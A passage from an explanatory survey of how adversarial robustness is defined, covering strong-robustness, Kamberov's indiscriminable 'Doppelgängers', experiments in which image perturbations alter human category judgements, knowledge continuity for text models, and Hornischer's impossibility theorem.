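| Some of the oracle's and some others | no | no |

An extra feature does harm only if the decision depends on it, and the theorem does not account for this. A constant classifier could compute any number of unnecessary features without its label ever changing. Wang and colleagues themselves count the constant classifier as strong-robust, though they call it useless.

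They also consider a stronger condition, under which two inputs are close for the model if and only if they are close for the oracle. This adds the converse requirement, with the oracle's distance in place of ℓ2. Strong-robustness does not require the converse. A model that uses only some of the oracle's features violates it and makes invariance errors, but still counts as strong-robust.

The framework is hard to apply because nobody can write down d₂ for human vision. Wang and colleagues use ℓ∞ distance as a substitute when they test image networks.

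### Inputs that an observer cannot tell apart

Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, defines closeness by what an observer can distinguish, which avoids choosing a norm. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, he calls two inputs *indiscriminable* to a person at a given time if the person cannot, at that time, acquire or use the knowledge that they are distinct. Any other input that a person cannot discriminate from x is a *Doppelgänger* of x. If a classifier labels x and its Doppelgänger differently, the two are *adversarial Doppelgängers*. A classifier with no adversarial Doppelgängers is *regular*.

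Regularity is the prediction-change version of robustness with the set of x's Doppelgängers in place of the ball around x. In Kamberov's example of a failure, the network MobileNetV2 labels two cat pictures "tabby" and "Persian", though most people cannot tell them apart. He contrasts this with a photograph of a Labrador that was labelled "Weimaraner" after being altered with the fast gradient sign method. People can easily see the alteration, so the original and altered photographs are not Doppelgängers. The distinction matters if a human operator checks a model's inputs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* treats attacks with a small ε as the greater risk because people rarely notice them.

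Whether a regular classifier can exist depends on chains of Doppelgängers. Suppose a person can tell two weights apart only if one is at least 2% heavier than the other. Then 100 g feels the same as 101.5 g, and 101.5 g feels the same as 103 g, but 100 g and 103 g feel different. A chain of 36 steps, each just under 2%, leads from 100 g to 200 g. However it is trained, a classifier that calls 100 g "light" and 200 g "heavy" must switch labels somewhere along the chain, and the two weights on either side of the switch are adversarial Doppelgängers.

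Chains divide the inputs into groups, with no chain between one group and another, and a regular classifier must give every input in a group the same label. Kamberov calls a classification problem with m labels *well defined* if some regular classifier uses all m of them, which excludes the constant classifier when m is at least 2. He shows that a problem can be well defined only if there are at least m groups. With four groups and two labels, for example, the groups can be split into two sets in seven ways, and any classifier that uses both labels but doesn't follow one of these splits has adversarial Doppelgängers.

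Whether a regular classifier can separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs depends on which images count as inputs. If every possible image counts, a chain of images connects a cat to a dog in steps too small to see, so no regular classifier can separate the two. If only realistic photographs count, there may be no such chain.

Kamberov defines the distance between two inputs by the shortest chain connecting them. If that chain has n steps, the distance is n/(n + 1). Doppelgängers are therefore always 1/2 apart, whatever their ℓ2 distance, and inputs that no chain connects are 1 apart.

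He also examines how accuracy relates to this kind of robustness, assuming that the true labelling is regular. Suppose each of two classes makes up half the data, and the Doppelgängers of any input make up at least 5% of the data. If a model labels more than 90% of each class correctly, its errors in each class make up less than 5% of the data, too few to include all the Doppelgängers of any input. Every misclassified input therefore has a correctly classified Doppelgänger. Kamberov calls such a classifier *hypersensitive*. Its robustness can improve only if its accuracy does, so there is no trade-off between the two. If the model instead labels less than 10% of each class correctly, every correctly classified input has a misclassified Doppelgänger.

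The result has little bearing on photographs, because a person would confuse a given photograph with only a tiny share of all others. If that share is a billionth of the class, the argument applies only if the model is right on more than 99.9999999% of the class. Kamberov acknowledges that a trade-off is possible when Doppelgängers are that rare. High accuracy also does not guarantee much robustness. If indiscriminable images form separate groups and a model mislabels 1% of each group, it is 99% accurate, yet every input has an adversarial Doppelgänger.

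### Changing what people see

Both proposals take human perception as the standard, and much of the field assumes that perception is stable under small changes to an image. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this assumption. The researchers altered photographs from Restricted ImageNet, using four versions of ResNet-50 to choose the changes. One was trained normally and the other three adversarially, with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

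Gaziv and colleagues focused on changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 30, because random changes of that size hardly affect people. According to the supplement to a later version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, participants chose the wrong category for 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random changes of size 30. Changes designed to fool the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people. But when the changes were generated using the network trained with a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers at size 30 differed from the original category.

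The changes could also steer people towards a chosen category. At size 30, participants picked the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph from that category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The method worked about as well on photographs from other sources, with success rates of 51% and 55%.

The altered images are still close to the originals by the usual standard, since two natural images are typically about 130 apart, but the changes are perceptible. A change of size 30 has a root-mean-square of 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels in an 8-bit image. Gaziv and colleagues note that attacks in most studies have a size of at most 3.

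Brief viewing does not seem to explain the effect. In a follow-up with changes of size 20, the share of disrupted answers stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Nobody saw an image for longer than that, so the experiment cannot show how people would label the images with more time.

These results undermine the method of choosing a safe ε by adding noise to images until people start making mistakes. A limit of 30 would have passed that test, even though well-chosen changes of that size alter people's answers. Human perception therefore resembles the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, which withstood heavy noise but failed under smaller, designed changes. The guided search doesn't give a safe ε either, because a better search might find smaller changes that also alter people's answers.

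Whether people or the model mislabel the altered images depends on what determines the true labelling c. If human judgement determines c, an altered photograph of a dog that people now call a cat should be labelled "cat", and a model that still answers "dog" makes an invariance error. A model that is constant within a distance of 30 would have to make such errors. If the subject of the original photograph determines c, the people who answer "cat" have made a sensitivity error, and human judgement is an imperfect proxy for the true label.

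*Ironing Out the Squiggles* proposes that a change to an image should alter a robust model's output only if it would also alter a person's judgement. By this standard, adversarially trained networks are much closer to people than ordinary networks are, but disrupting people still took changes about twice as large as disrupting the robust network to the same degree. The proposal covers only sensitivity errors, not invariance errors. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* notes that researchers have not yet measured how people's judgements vary under *large* changes that leave the label the same.

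Perturbations within the usual limits may still change what people see in some images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 after which both a model and human observers classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Benchmarks would count these as successful attacks on the model. The paper reports finding such cases "not infrequently" among the attacks that fooled its model, an ensemble designed for robustness, so that frequency does not apply to photographs in general.

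Gaziv's group has since moved from studying people's reports to studying neural activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) change images to control the activity of neurons in high-level visual areas.

### Text has no natural distance

Images have obvious candidates for a distance, but Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that text has none, and that no single distance could suit every task. Their example is the pair "I am happy" and "I am sad". Counting edited words puts them one word apart whatever the task, but a classifier of sentence structure should treat them alike and a sentiment classifier should not.

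They propose to measure distance inside the model instead. Take an example with input x and correct label y, and compare it with a second example x′, y′ drawn at random from the data. The **volatility** of the first example at layer k is the average, over the second, of

|loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / dₖ(x, x′)

where dₖ is the distance between the activations that the two inputs produce in layer k. If one review has a loss of 0.1 and another has a loss of 2.1, and their activations are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 4. If they are 10 apart, it is 0.2. A model has *knowledge continuity* at layer k if its average volatility over the data is below a chosen bound.

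Knowledge continuity resembles a Lipschitz bound, but the numerator contains the loss, which depends on the correct label. Suppose a sentiment model gives "I am happy" and "I am sad" nearly identical activations and calls both positive. The outputs barely differ, so the pair satisfies a Lipschitz bound. But the loss is small for the first sentence and large for the second, so the ratio is very large. Knowledge continuity therefore penalises some invariance errors, which the perturbation bound rewards.

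Sun and colleagues prove that low volatility limits the probability that the loss changes much when the activations move a short distance. For a given distance, the bound on this probability is proportional to the average volatility. The guarantee is statistical, so it does not protect any particular sentence. It also applies to distances between activations, but an attacker edits words, and a single edit might move the activations a long way.

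Even if we measure distance inside the model, we still have to choose which distance to use. Sun and colleagues point out that if dₖ places any two different inputs extremely far apart, volatility falls towards zero and robustness becomes trivial. Even with an ordinary distance, volatility depends on the scale of the activations, just as a Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the scores.

Volatility was still useful in their experiments on film reviews. Averaged over the layers, it explained 35% of the variation across a range of language models in how often TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, succeeded. They then added a penalty on volatility to the training loss. The table shows accuracy on the reviews.

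| Model | No attack, ordinary training | TextFooler, ordinary training | TextFooler, trained on its attacks | No attack, volatility penalty | TextFooler, volatility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.6% | 47.9% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 93.6% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| T5 | 93.7% | 53.9% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 89.3% |

The penalty helped more than training on the attack, and did not lower ordinary accuracy. The gains were much smaller on ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and T5's accuracy on the third part of ANLI fell from 46.0% to 44.3%.

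### Can any precise notion of robustness work?

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, asks whether the trouble lies in the particular distances researchers have chosen or in what they want from robustness. A simple case uses a chain like Kamberov's, with a fixed ε in place of indiscriminability. Suppose a path of realistic images connects any two realistic images, and a model that labels an image "2" must give the same label to everything within ε. The model must then label either every realistic image "2" or none, because any image labelled "2" is connected to every other by steps shorter than ε, and the label must stay the same at each step.

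The conclusion is weaker if gaps separate the inputs into clusters, because the label must then be constant only within each cluster. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that such gaps exist, at least within standard datasets.

Another response is to require robustness on a stated share of inputs, as certified robust accuracy does, so that a model may fail near its boundary. A further option is to let the model abstain. On the threshold task, it could answer "below" up to 0.45, "above" from 0.55, and "don't know" in between. With ε = 0.05, an attacker cannot turn "below" into "above" but can still force an abstention.

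Hornischer's main theorem does not assume a distance or a path. It concerns the behaviours of a model that we can trust, such as labelling an image "7", and it has four premises:

- **Factivity:** If a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows that behaviour on the input.
- **Robustness:** If a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- **Countermodels:** If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input, possibly another one, on which it is *robustly* absent.
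- **Moore-closure:** If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it.

To see how the premises conflict, call an input *trickable* if the model does not label it "7" but does label some similar input "7".

1. Suppose that labelling an image "7" is trustworthy and that some input is trickable.
2. By Moore-closure, not being trickable is also trustworthy, and it is absent on this input.
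3. By Countermodels, there is an input s on which it is robustly absent, so every input similar to s is trickable.
4. The model does not label trickable inputs "7", so it labels nothing similar to s "7".
5. By Factivity, s itself is trickable, so the model labels something similar to s "7", which contradicts step 4.

Therefore, no input can be trickable. Together with the Robustness premise, this means that if the model gives the label "7" to anything similar to an input, it gives "7" to everything similar to that input, so the label has no boundary. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth *can* be known, every truth already *is* known.

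Hornischer applies the theorem to three readings of robustness. With a fixed ε, all four premises hold and the result is trivial. The Robustness premise is enough by itself because distance is symmetric. If x′ is within ε of x and has the label "7", then x must also have that label, so x cannot be trickable. Anyone who keeps a fixed ε therefore cannot require robustness at every input.

A weaker reading requires only *some* positive radius at each input, which may shrink near the boundary. This avoids triviality. Suppose a model answers "above" for every number greater than 0.5. The input 0.5 is trickable, because inputs arbitrarily close to it are labelled "above". But no input is robustly trickable, because moving slightly off the boundary in either direction gives an input that isn't trickable.

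Countermodels is the premise most open to doubt, because the proof applies it to resistance to tricks. That resistance fails only at the boundary, and there is no reason to expect a boundary to contain a whole neighbourhood of inputs where it fails. The premise sounds plausible for a plain label, since a clearly written 2 is robustly not a 7. Hornischer notes, however, that a slightly stricter condition on trustworthy behaviours rescues Countermodels but gives up Moore-closure.

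The weaker reading also has a serious defect. If a network's scores vary continuously with its input and it answers "stop sign" whenever the probability exceeds 0.9, then every input that gets this answer has some positive radius within which the answer stays the same, even if that radius is too small for a computer to represent. Every network of this kind would count as robust, even without being trained for robustness.

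Hornischer considers a probabilistic reading a promising compromise. It calls a label robust if a large enough share of nearby inputs, such as 70%, receive it, with closer inputs counting for more. This reading can avoid triviality by giving up Countermodels, and it does not automatically count every network as robust. But meeting this standard is little evidence of resistance to attackers. The participants in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment would meet it at a distance of 30 if the nearby images were random, but not if the images were selected using a robust network.
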